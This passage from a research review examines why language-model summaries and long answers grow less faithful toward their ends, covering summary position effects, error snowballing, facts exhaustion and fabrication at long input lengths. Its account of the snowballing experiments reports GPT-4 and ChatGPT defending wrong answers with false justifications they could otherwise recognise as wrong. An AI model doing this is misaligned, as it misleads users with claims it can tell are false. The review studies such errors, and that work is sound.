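Length did lower GPT-4o mini's faithfulness scores, by roughly the same amount throughout the summary. The first fifth averaged 0.81 in short summaries and about 0.75 in long ones, while the last fifth averaged 0.68 in short summaries and 0.62 in long ones.

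Input length made no consistent difference. When Llama wrote short summaries of Wikipedia articles, its average gap rose from 4.7 points for the four shortest inputs to 8.4 for the four longest. With scientific preprints, it fell from 8.0 to 4.7. However, the longest input was only about 6,000 words, a small fraction of what current models accept.

Llama's endings scored lower for every kind of document, at every input length, in both short and long summaries. But the rest of the summary did not always decline steadily, as its long summaries show (again averaged over the eight input lengths):

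| Source | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| Medical papers | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 8.2 |
| Government reports | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 5.4 |

The opening also scored clearly lower than the two parts after it, except with Wikipedia. If models simply lost track of the source as they wrote, the opening should be the most faithful part.

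### Whether the low scores mean errors

Another possible explanation is the scoring method. HHEM checked sentences against one passage at a time, so like other checkers that work this way, it could give low scores to true sentences that combine several passages. Openings and endings often contain such sentences, for instance "the report finds that costs rose in all three programmes".

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, show that factual consistency scores can depend heavily on how much source text is used as evidence. They tested six automatic metrics that compare each summary sentence with its closest matches in the source and keep the best score. When they added the two sentences on either side of each match, AlignScore's average score for the same summaries of legal judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64. MiniCheck's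 average rose from 0.47 to 0.60, while two other metrics hardly changed.

Mujahid and colleagues also looked at claims whose meaning overlapped with many parts of the source. These tended to score lower in the legal texts and science fiction stories, as the alternative explanation predicts, but higher in answers based on several scientific papers, perhaps because those papers repeated the same point. They had no human labels, so they could not tell how many of the low-scoring claims were wrong.

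Summaries written by people provide some evidence that the scoring method does not penalise all endings. In the 2025 experiment, their scores dipped in the middle but recovered at the end. However, people may end summaries differently from models. A model often adds a closing paragraph that restates the main points, whereas the introduction of a Wikipedia article usually stops after its last fact.

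Human labels avoid the problem, because a person can combine evidence from several places. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) asked six clinicians to check 29 summaries of hospital stays (245 sentences) written by a model trained on records from a New York hospital. The clinicians labelled each condition, treatment or action in a summary, and could search all of the patient's notes. They found mistakes in 18% of these items, and the share rose as the summary went on.

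The later sentences also covered different topics, since the summaries began with the history of the illness, moved on to procedures and ended with discharge instructions. The increase in errors may therefore reflect harder topics, and it was measured in only one model, which is now obsolete.

The same study weakens the objection to narrow evidence. Automatic metrics agreed best with the clinicians, with an average correlation of 0.46, when the metrics received only about one source sentence for each summary sentence. The average was 0.09 when they received as much of the full notes as they could take. Adding more text can therefore make a checker worse, but these metrics were poor at reading long inputs, so the result does not prove that one sentence is enough evidence. Matching single passages can also make a false sentence look true. One summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" word for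 word from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge.

A larger set of human labels shows late errors in much shorter texts. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses, averaging 131 words, from six models of 2023. Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. Unsupported words were significantly more likely to appear towards the end of news summaries and answers to questions.

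In the third task, describing a restaurant or bar from a database entry and a few reviews, relatively more of the errors fell in the first half. This was because the models often got attributes of the business wrong, and those attributes came early. Some models, for example, treated an empty field in the database as a "no". Niu and colleagues mapped where errors occurred but did not measure the error rate in each part.

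Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show the same tendency when they describe pictures. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) recorded the position of every object that three such models mentioned when describing 500 photographs, and found that invented objects became more frequent as the descriptions went on. These errors can't come from combining passages, since each object is either in the picture or not. But the models may run out of obvious things to mention, much as the facts-exhaustion hypothesis supposes that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first. *From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) also found late errors in summaries of several documents.

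The drop is unlikely to be only a product of HHEM, because people found late errors in two separate sets of texts. Its size is much less certain. Wider evidence can raise one metric's scores by 28 points, so a gap of 8 points could shrink considerably under a different scoring method. Human labels for the last fifth of the same summaries would show by how much.

### Attention and the attempted remedies

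In the 2025 experiment, the researchers also looked for a cause in the models' attention. They divided the context, covering both the source and the summary written so far, into blocks of 100 tokens. They measured the average attention weight on each block while the model wrote the first, middle and last sentences. By the last sentence, the weight had shifted from the source towards the model's own text.

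Some of this shift is automatic. When the model writes the first sentence, there is no earlier summary to attend to. After 1,200 tokens of summary on an 8,000-token source, a model that attended equally to every token would put 87% of the weight on the source. The shift could also result from what the model is writing. A sentence that sums up the summary draws more on the summary than on the source, whether or not it is accurate. The measurements therefore show that the shift and the lower scores occur together, but not that one causes the other.

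*Anchoring the Cache* (Fu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports an experiment that changes the attention. The researchers tested models that save memory by discarding part of their stored record of the context. Aggressive compression raised hallucination scores to as much as 3.36 times their normal level. The researchers then removed the model's own text from the record used by retrieval heads, the parts of the attention mechanism that fetch information from the source. This lowered the hallucination score of Llama 3 8B by up to 5.48 points on average. A model's own text can therefore draw its attention away from the source, at least when the record of the source is incomplete. The figures cover whole summaries, so they do not show whether the endings improved most.

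Attention also cannot account for every error, because a model can attend to the right passage and still misreport it. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) tested a detector that flags attention spread over irrelevant parts of the source. In machine translation, the detector rated a translation with no basis in the source as more suspect than a sound one about 94% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the translation was partly based on the source. On summaries, its balanced accuracy was only 57%.

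The 2025 experiment tested remedies on long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia articles by Llama 3.1 8B. Without a remedy, the gap was 10.3 points. It fell to 2.0 when the model summarised the article in chunks of 2,048 tokens and then merged the partial summaries. It rose to 15.8 with context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the source and favours words that the source makes more likely.

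Neither result is easy to interpret. A summary merged from chunks may consist mostly of sentences that each draw on one place in the article, and HHEM scores such sentences most generously. The gap can also grow if the earlier parts improve while the ending stays the same. Context-aware decoding might have this effect. Late in a summary, the model's own text already contains much of the source's information, so hiding the source changes the model's predictions less and the method makes smaller corrections.

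### The middle of the source

Researchers had already found that models answering questions make less use of information in the middle of a long context than of information at the beginning or end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Later work found that summaries also draw less on the middle of their sources. This is a problem of coverage, because a summary can leave out the middle without saying anything false. Wan and colleagues asked whether models are also less faithful in what they do report from the middle.

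The researchers used six collections of texts. Two contained scientific and medical papers, each divided into five sections. The other four contained sets of documents. One had abstracts of related papers, two had news articles, and the fourth was SummHay, in which each set has 100 documents and about 88,000 words. For five of the collections, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models each summarised 100 examples. For SummHay, they used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

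Scoring a whole summary against each document separately would have confused faithfulness with coverage. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each accurately reporting a different document. Only one sentence in five would match any given document, so the summary would appear to be 20% faithful to each. Wan and colleagues therefore used MiniCheck to assign each sentence to the document that best supported it, and counted only that score.

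Faithfulness followed a U-shape for the papers, the abstracts and one of the news collections, with sentences about the middle documents less faithful than those about the first or last. The Mixtral models showed more of a bias towards the beginning. In the other news collection, where the prompt asked models to combine the articles, the trend was closer to a straight line. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini did better on them but had a lower average.

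Assigning each sentence to its best match works poorly for invented sentences, which have no true source but still lower the score of whichever document they are assigned to. The researchers repeated the analysis with a separate tool for matching sentences to sources, and with GPT-4o as the checker on four of the collections, and found much the same shape. MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of only 63% against human labels. Its mistakes could create a U-shape if they depend on the content, although random mistakes would flatten one. The middle of a scientific paper contains its methods and results, which are harder to report and to check than an introduction.

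To separate the effects of position and content, Wan and colleagues ranked the documents by similarity to a reference summary, placed the most similar ones at the beginning, middle or end of the input, and had GPT-4o summarise the documents again. MiniCheck scored each document on its own, so the new order could not affect the checker. The table gives the average faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Source | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
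|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Abstracts of related papers | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. Their figures give little support for putting the important documents first, which never scored highest of the three rearranged orders. For both kinds of paper, the rearranged order with the important sections in the middle scored highest, although with 100 summaries per collection, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. This suggests that the U-shape for papers has more to do with what the middle sections contain than with where they are. The abstracts, which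 come in no particular order, show the clearest effect of position. Faithfulness was about six points lower with the important abstracts in the middle than at either end.

SummHay had by far the largest difference, with a score 21.9 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first. The researchers suggest that models give more weight to the end once the input is long enough. Readers in *FABLES* similarly complained that Claude 3 Opus's summaries of novels sometimes dwelt too much on the ending.

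In a further test, the models wrote a new summary each time another document was added. Faithfulness declined steadily for the abstracts, fell and then recovered for both kinds of paper, and rose for the news articles with most models. The recoveries may mean that models had begun to favour the later documents. A simpler possibility is that each added document gives every summary sentence another chance of a good match, so scores can rise even if the summaries are no more accurate.

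A summary often follows the order of its source, so the effects of position in the source and position in the summary are easy to confuse. If the middle of the source were the only problem, a summary in the same order should be weakest in the middle and recover at the end. The human-written summaries in the 2025 experiment followed that pattern, but the models' summaries did not. "Lost in the middle" therefore does not explain the low scores at the end of the models' summaries. Asking models to summarise the same document forwards and backwards would separate the two effects more directly.

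As a remedy, Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to pay special attention to the first, middle or last documents, which helped somewhat. Telling it to focus on the middle made the middle of the summary more faithful than the ordinary prompt did in only two of the five collections. On the medical papers, telling it to focus on the beginning made the middle more faithful than telling it to focus on the middle did.

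Three methods that were more elaborate than the ordinary prompt did worse on every collection. One summarised each document separately and merged the results, one revised a running summary after each new document, and one combined summaries made from every possible order of the documents. The running summary often reflected only the first or last document.

Merging lowered faithfulness here, although it nearly closed the gap in the 2025 experiment. The two trials measured different things, since a summary can be equally faithful throughout and still be less faithful overall. They also asked for very different lengths. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o compress several summaries into about six sentences, which forces it to combine and reword claims a second time. A merged summary of several hundred words can keep more of the original sentences. Someone choosing a method for long reports should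 therefore test it at the length they need.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on models from 2026. *LongNovel* tested newer models, but only as checkers, and does not report where in the summaries the errors were. So the evidence for late errors in long summaries comes from small 2024 models given short inputs, and the evidence about the middle of the source comes from larger models of the same period.

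## Experiments on why longer answers contain more errors

Summaries by small models become less faithful towards the end, and the models' attention shifts towards their own text at the same time, but this does not establish a cause. Experiments on answers written from memory give stronger evidence about the cause, because researchers can change the requested length, the opening sentence or the topic and measure the effect on the error rate. These studies measure factuality, since the answers have no source document.

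### The same biography at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They scored the answers with BAFE, their own checker.

The factual precision of the biographies, meaning the share of their claims that were supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Longer answers therefore contained more errors both because they made more claims and because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

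These averages suggest that the error rate jumps after the first hundred words and then barely rises. If the longer biographies begin like the short ones and have as many claims per hundred words, the error rate would be 2 × 7.8% − 5.5% = 10.1% in the second hundred words and (5 × 9.5% − 2 × 7.8%) ÷ 3 = 10.6% in the last three hundred. In a related test, 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence had support, compared with 92.0% of those in the second and 90.8% of all those after the first. Biographies tend to open with a nationality, a profession and a date of birth, which the model is most likely to get right.

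The size of the drop is uncertain because it is only four percentage points and depends on the checker, BAFE, which disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, which BAFE's single web search is less likely to confirm even when they are true.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on biographies. Early errors might lead to later ones (error propagation), the growing text might make the model less accurate (long context), or the model might run out of facts it can produce reliably and start generating unreliable claims (facts exhaustion).

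### Whether one error leads to another

To test error propagation, Zhao and colleagues labelled each claim 0 if it had support and 1 if it did not, and calculated how strongly the labels in a biography depend on earlier ones:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the label of claim t, x̄ is the average label in that biography, and the lag k is how many places apart the two compared claims are. The upper sum runs over all pairs of claims k places apart, and the lower one over all claims. A value near zero means that an error does not help predict whether the claim k places later is wrong. At lag one, the value was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. At longer lags it was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues concluded that errors propagate only weakly and briefly.

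Even a small correlation, such as 0.1, can mean a large change in risk when errors are rare. If claims are labelled 0 or 1, the lag-one correlation is roughly the error rate after a wrong claim minus the error rate after a right one. If 9.5% of claims are wrong overall, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of about 19% after a wrong claim and 9% after a right one. This doubling applies only to the next claim. It also doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one mistake about a film can produce both a wrong title and a wrong year.

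For a more direct test, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Opening | Precision of first sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

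The false opening did not make the rest of the biography less accurate. But if most of the changes resembled the one to Ford's birthday, the test was easy, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A wrong profession, or a mix-up between two people with the same name, would affect many more later claims.

In an earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect by choosing questions where a wrong answer forces further errors. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, they asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they listed some flights and asked whether the flights connected two cities, which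 they never did.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question, and then defended the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, yet when asked separately it said that 13 is not a factor. In fresh sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model defended a wrong answer with false claims it could otherwise have avoided. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have failed nearly every question about primes. The overall error rates are therefore weak evidence of how common snowballing is in ordinary use.

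The two studies are compatible because they involve different kinds of claims. Once a model has said that 9677 is not prime, any factors it gives must be wrong, but a model that gets a person's birthday wrong can still describe their career correctly. Snowballing is probably more likely in an argument or a diagnosis than in a biography, since more of the claims depend on earlier ones.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators, and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. Reasoning models now do this by default. Step-by-step reasoning does not remove the problem completely, because a mistake in an early step can cause mistakes in later ones. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

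### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether a false statement makes later errors in the same answer more likely. They collected 111 cases in which a model answering an obscure factual question had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, ALLaM-2-7B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

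But inserting a different wrong fact had about the same effect as inserting the correct one. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both cases, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked for the fact on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. Unlike in the snowballing experiments, the models were not justifying a claim they could identify as false.

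The drop from 92.5% also exaggerates how much harm the original error did. Sadi and colleagues had selected answers that made further claims based on a mistake, so almost any rewriting was likely to look like an improvement. The comparison between the two replacements avoids this problem. Like the biography experiment, it showed no measurable benefit from a true opening.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues instead that early errors lead to further errors, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. The study used Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, and used Claude with web search to check the claims. The table covers answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

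| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio keeps rising with model size, mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim, but the difference hardly changes from 1.7B upwards. Qwen3-8B's difference of 0.21 is close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies may have found much the same dependence, although one describes it as weak and the other as snowballing.

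Differences between topics may also explain some of Chakrabarti's effect. An answer about an obscure topic can contain errors throughout, and therefore many pairs of consecutive errors, even if none causes the next. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong only partly solves this problem. Zhao and colleagues' formula handles it better because it compares each claim with the average for its own answer.

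Chakrabarti also tried to prevent later errors directly, by comparing the model's predictions with those of a larger model in the same family. Where the two diverged sharply, the method lowered the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Because the method uses the larger model, some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge, and Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what a practical method could achieve.

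### Whether the text already written is a burden

A model might make more errors simply because it has already written more, even if the earlier text is accurate. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words.

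The length of the first section made almost no difference to precision. With about 100 words on early life, the precision of the career section was 92.50%, and with about 400 it was 92.26%. With personal life as the first topic, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. This is good evidence that a few hundred extra words do not lower precision. The test does not cover reports of several thousand words, and it would also miss any drop that happens within the first 100 words, because the first section was always at least that long.

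An experiment suggests that such an early effect exists, at least in mechanical tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. Each task had exactly one correct long answer, so software could mark every part of a model's answer without an LLM judge. The models were more accurate early in their answers than later.

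To find out why longer answers contain more errors, the researchers used a task in which a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They edited letters the model had already written, making right ones wrong or wrong ones right, and had it produce the next letter again. Earlier errors made the next letter less likely to be right, which is direct evidence of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten. Adding errors also lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

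Longer answers were less accurate even when the share of earlier errors was the same. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded, as 95% of the drop had occurred by about the 67th letter. The effect was still large, with an estimated drop of 0.43 in the chance of a correct letter.

The DNA results may differ from the biography results for at least two reasons. Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence at the start of a text with about 60 further claims, whereas Amit and colleagues could corrupt a large part of the answer. A run of wrong letters may also lead the model to follow a different rule, which a single wrong birthday would not suggest. Biographies with false claims scattered throughout would be a closer comparison. Until someone tests them, the DNA results are weak evidence about how errors spread in prose.

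### Running out of reliable facts

To test facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's long answers on one topic with answers of the same length on two. They asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their personal life. They also asked for both topics in one answer, at 200 words each, then repeated this with the order reversed. Both conditions therefore produced the same total number of words on each topic.

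Precision was 82.49% when each answer covered one topic and 85.35% when it covered both. For early life and career, the figures were 86.02% and 88.27%. Covering both topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair. Since the length was constant, the extra errors must be related to how much the model had to say about each topic. The choice of topic mattered at least as much as length, though. Even 88.27% is below the 90.5% for general biographies of 500 words, where the model could choose what to include.

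Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. Their experiment supports the idea that the model does worse when it has to write at length about one topic, but it does not show that the model gives its most reliable facts first. They couldn't observe which facts GPT-4o had learned, and one of their examples fits the hypothesis poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word version gave February 2010, so the model had not run out of facts about the appointment.

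In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found a similar inconsistency using facts chosen in advance. They put 3,000 factual questions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, asking each question on its own and also as part of a request for five facts about the same topic. Almost all of the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

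Facts exhaustion cannot easily explain a lower score on the same questions, because the model cannot choose the facts it recalls most reliably. The fall in accuracy from the first fact to the fifth is harder to interpret, because an OpenAI model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have put better-known facts first. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when each is asked alone would test this.

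Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. Accuracy rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. ul Islam and colleagues think this confirms snowballing. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and a model that gets four facts right is probably answering questions about a topic on which it is usually accurate. The runs could therefore arise even if no answer influenced the next.

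### When the facts are on the page

These findings concern knowledge stored in the model. In summarisation, the facts are in the source, and a model rarely runs out of them when the document is long. GPT-4o mini's short summaries of Wikipedia articles had used only a small part of the material when their faithfulness scores dropped, so facts exhaustion in the strict sense cannot explain the drop.

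Longer summaries might contain more errors because the model begins with points that are prominent in the source, then moves on to details scattered across several passages or to general remarks that no passage directly supports. None of these studies tested this explanation. An experiment could do so by keeping the length of the summary fixed and varying how much information the source contains.

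Experiments with images come close to that design. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* found that invented objects became more frequent as descriptions went on. The researchers then cropped each photograph to about a third of its area and had the same three older models describe what was left. In a separate test, they left the photograph whole but added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details.

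Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. This suggests that the models had fewer real objects left to mention and began to guess sooner, since removing part of the picture should not have moved the errors if they depended only on the length of the description. Adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt moved the errors earlier still. The researchers attribute this to the models' drive for completeness. This is close to facts exhaustion, except that the model runs out of things in the picture to describe rather than facts it remembers. The researchers also suggest that having to stay coherent without repeating earlier content scatters the models' attention over the image.

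When the researchers used five prompts for each photograph, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. Errors that built up by chance as the text grew would repeat less often. One weakness is that cropping also cuts objects in half and removes their surroundings, which could make the remaining objects harder to recognise. The position measure also shows only where the errors fall, not whether their total number rose.

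Models can also add material when the source text is short. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), language models rewrote doctors' messages to patients to sound more empathetic. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the rewrite contained between 1.45 and 1.90 times as many facts on average, depending on the model. Messages of more than 600 characters gained hardly any. Mistral's precision was 0.88 on long messages but only 0.65 on short ones, apparently because it added invented details to the short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length, so this kind of padding is avoidable.

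For summaries, the requested length relative to the amount of content in the source therefore matters more than the word count. A two-page summary of a two-page memo is more likely to contain padding than a two-page summary of a long report.

### Studies that disagree about length

Not every study finds that longer answers are less accurate. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which longer image descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tested several models on questions with false premises and found that answers of 400 to 800 characters were generally more accurate than those under 200. Very short answers often had no room to correct the premise. Answer length can also reflect how complicated the question is, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

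Comparisons between models can make longer answers look better. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer legal answers tended to meet all the marking criteria more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability, because GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Marking criteria like these also reward coverage, and longer answers have room to cover more. In one test in *Beyond Precision*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers and had higher recall but lower precision.

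Other studies report a large effect of length because they measure only whether a response contains any hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A constant error rate per claim would produce the same rise if the longest responses had about six times as many claims and the errors were independent, since 1 − 0.73^6 is about 85%. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that 97% of the longest fifth of responses about chest X-rays contained a hallucination, which could likewise reflect a larger number of claims rather than a higher error rate per claim.

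Chakrabarti's study avoids this problem by counting claims and recording where each one appears in the answer. It also covers 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, which makes it a useful check on results from GPT-4o alone. On open-ended factual questions, all 11 models had higher error rates for claims later in the answer. From the start of the answer to the end, the rate rose from about 11% to roughly 28% for Qwen3-32B and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B.

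Qwen3-32B's error rate at the end of an answer was less than half of Qwen3-0.6B's at the start. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is based on the larger proportional rise in their error rate, and it is misleading for anyone choosing a model. A larger model's error rate can still rise later in an answer, even though it makes far fewer errors overall.

### Reasoning models and much longer outputs

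Length can also come from reasoning, because a model may write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. QwQ-32B had an average precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and gave more details. DeepSeek-R1 also hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 but gave fewer details, so longer answers cannot be the whole explanation. Unreliable claims in the working may carry over into the answer, a possibility that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out to address.

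Reasoning greatly improved precision in the tasks used by Amit and colleagues, where models could work out the correct answer from the prompt, but it made the models' confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning helps with a calculation but cannot supply a date that the model never learned. These results are for particular models, and the models tested in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* are now old.

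Evidence on outputs of several thousand words comes mainly from deep research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and write a report. *DeepFact* (2026) identified 27% of the claims in its test set as unsupported, excluding errors that the researchers had planted. The errors included invented findings, claims attributed to the wrong paper and local results presented as general ones. This figure cannot show whether length caused the errors, because there were no shorter reports by the same systems for comparison.

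*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looked for chains of errors by checking whether later claims and actions followed from earlier hallucinations. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the work. This is consistent with agents building on their early findings, as the models in the snowballing experiments built on their first answer. However, early errors also have more steps after them, so some concentration at the start would appear even if early and late errors were equally likely to affect any given later step. Researchers could measure propagation more directly by correcting one early finding and rerunning the rest of the search, with a control run that replaces a true finding with another true one.

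## What longer input does, tested on documents with known answers

Real documents make it hard to measure how input length affects hallucination. Long and short reports also differ in subject and difficulty, a model may have seen either during training, and automatic checkers make different mistakes at different lengths. Several researchers therefore build the input themselves, so they know every fact in it and can control its length. Their inputs are also much longer than the 1,000 to 8,000 tokens used in the experiments on summary endings, where input length made no consistent difference.

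### Documents written from a database

Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a test that generates documents from a database of invented facts. A program fills the database with people, companies, dates and sums of money, then inserts them into templates for leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, without a language model writing any of the text. The same agent can close a lease, file a report and receive an evaluation, as in a real company's files.

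The database holds the answer to every question, so software can mark the replies without a human or an LLM judge. About half of the questions are about a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. About 40% require combining documents, for instance to count a landlord's leases. The rest are about things the documents don't contain. Some of these are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, with a name taken from the same pool as the names that do appear so that it sounds just as plausible. Others are about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

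The fabrication rate measures how often a model answers questions about things that aren't in the documents. A wrong rent for a real lease may be a misreading, but any figure given for a tenant who doesn't exist is invented. The pet deposit is less clear-cut, because the model could have taken it from another lease.

### Fabrication at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens

In March 2026, Roig reported a much larger run of the test in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, using 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 35 answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 about 128,000 tokens and 11 about 200,000, because the others did not support the longer inputs. Each model answered eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For some of the models, the table gives each one's lowest fabrication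 rate at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
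| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35% | 28.33% | not tested |

Of the 26 models Roig tested at both lengths, 19 fabricated more at 128,000 tokens than at the shorter length, and seven fabricated less. The median change was an increase of 3.8 percentage points, and the median relative increase was about 15%. Roig writes that fabrication rises steeply with length, "nearly tripling at 128K", but this was not typical and describes the best model, GLM 4.5, whose rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19%.

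GLM 4.5's increase also depends on very few answers. The published percentages are consistent with 126 questions about things absent from the documents, each asked eight times. If so, the model invented about 12 of 1,008 answers at the shorter length, and one or two awkward questions could account for all of them.

The lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, 10.25%, was Qwen3 Next 80B's, which had started at 7.04%. The figures 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25% therefore come from two models and don't show a single model's rate rising. Of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next was tested at 200,000. Roig's finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of how the best models would have done.

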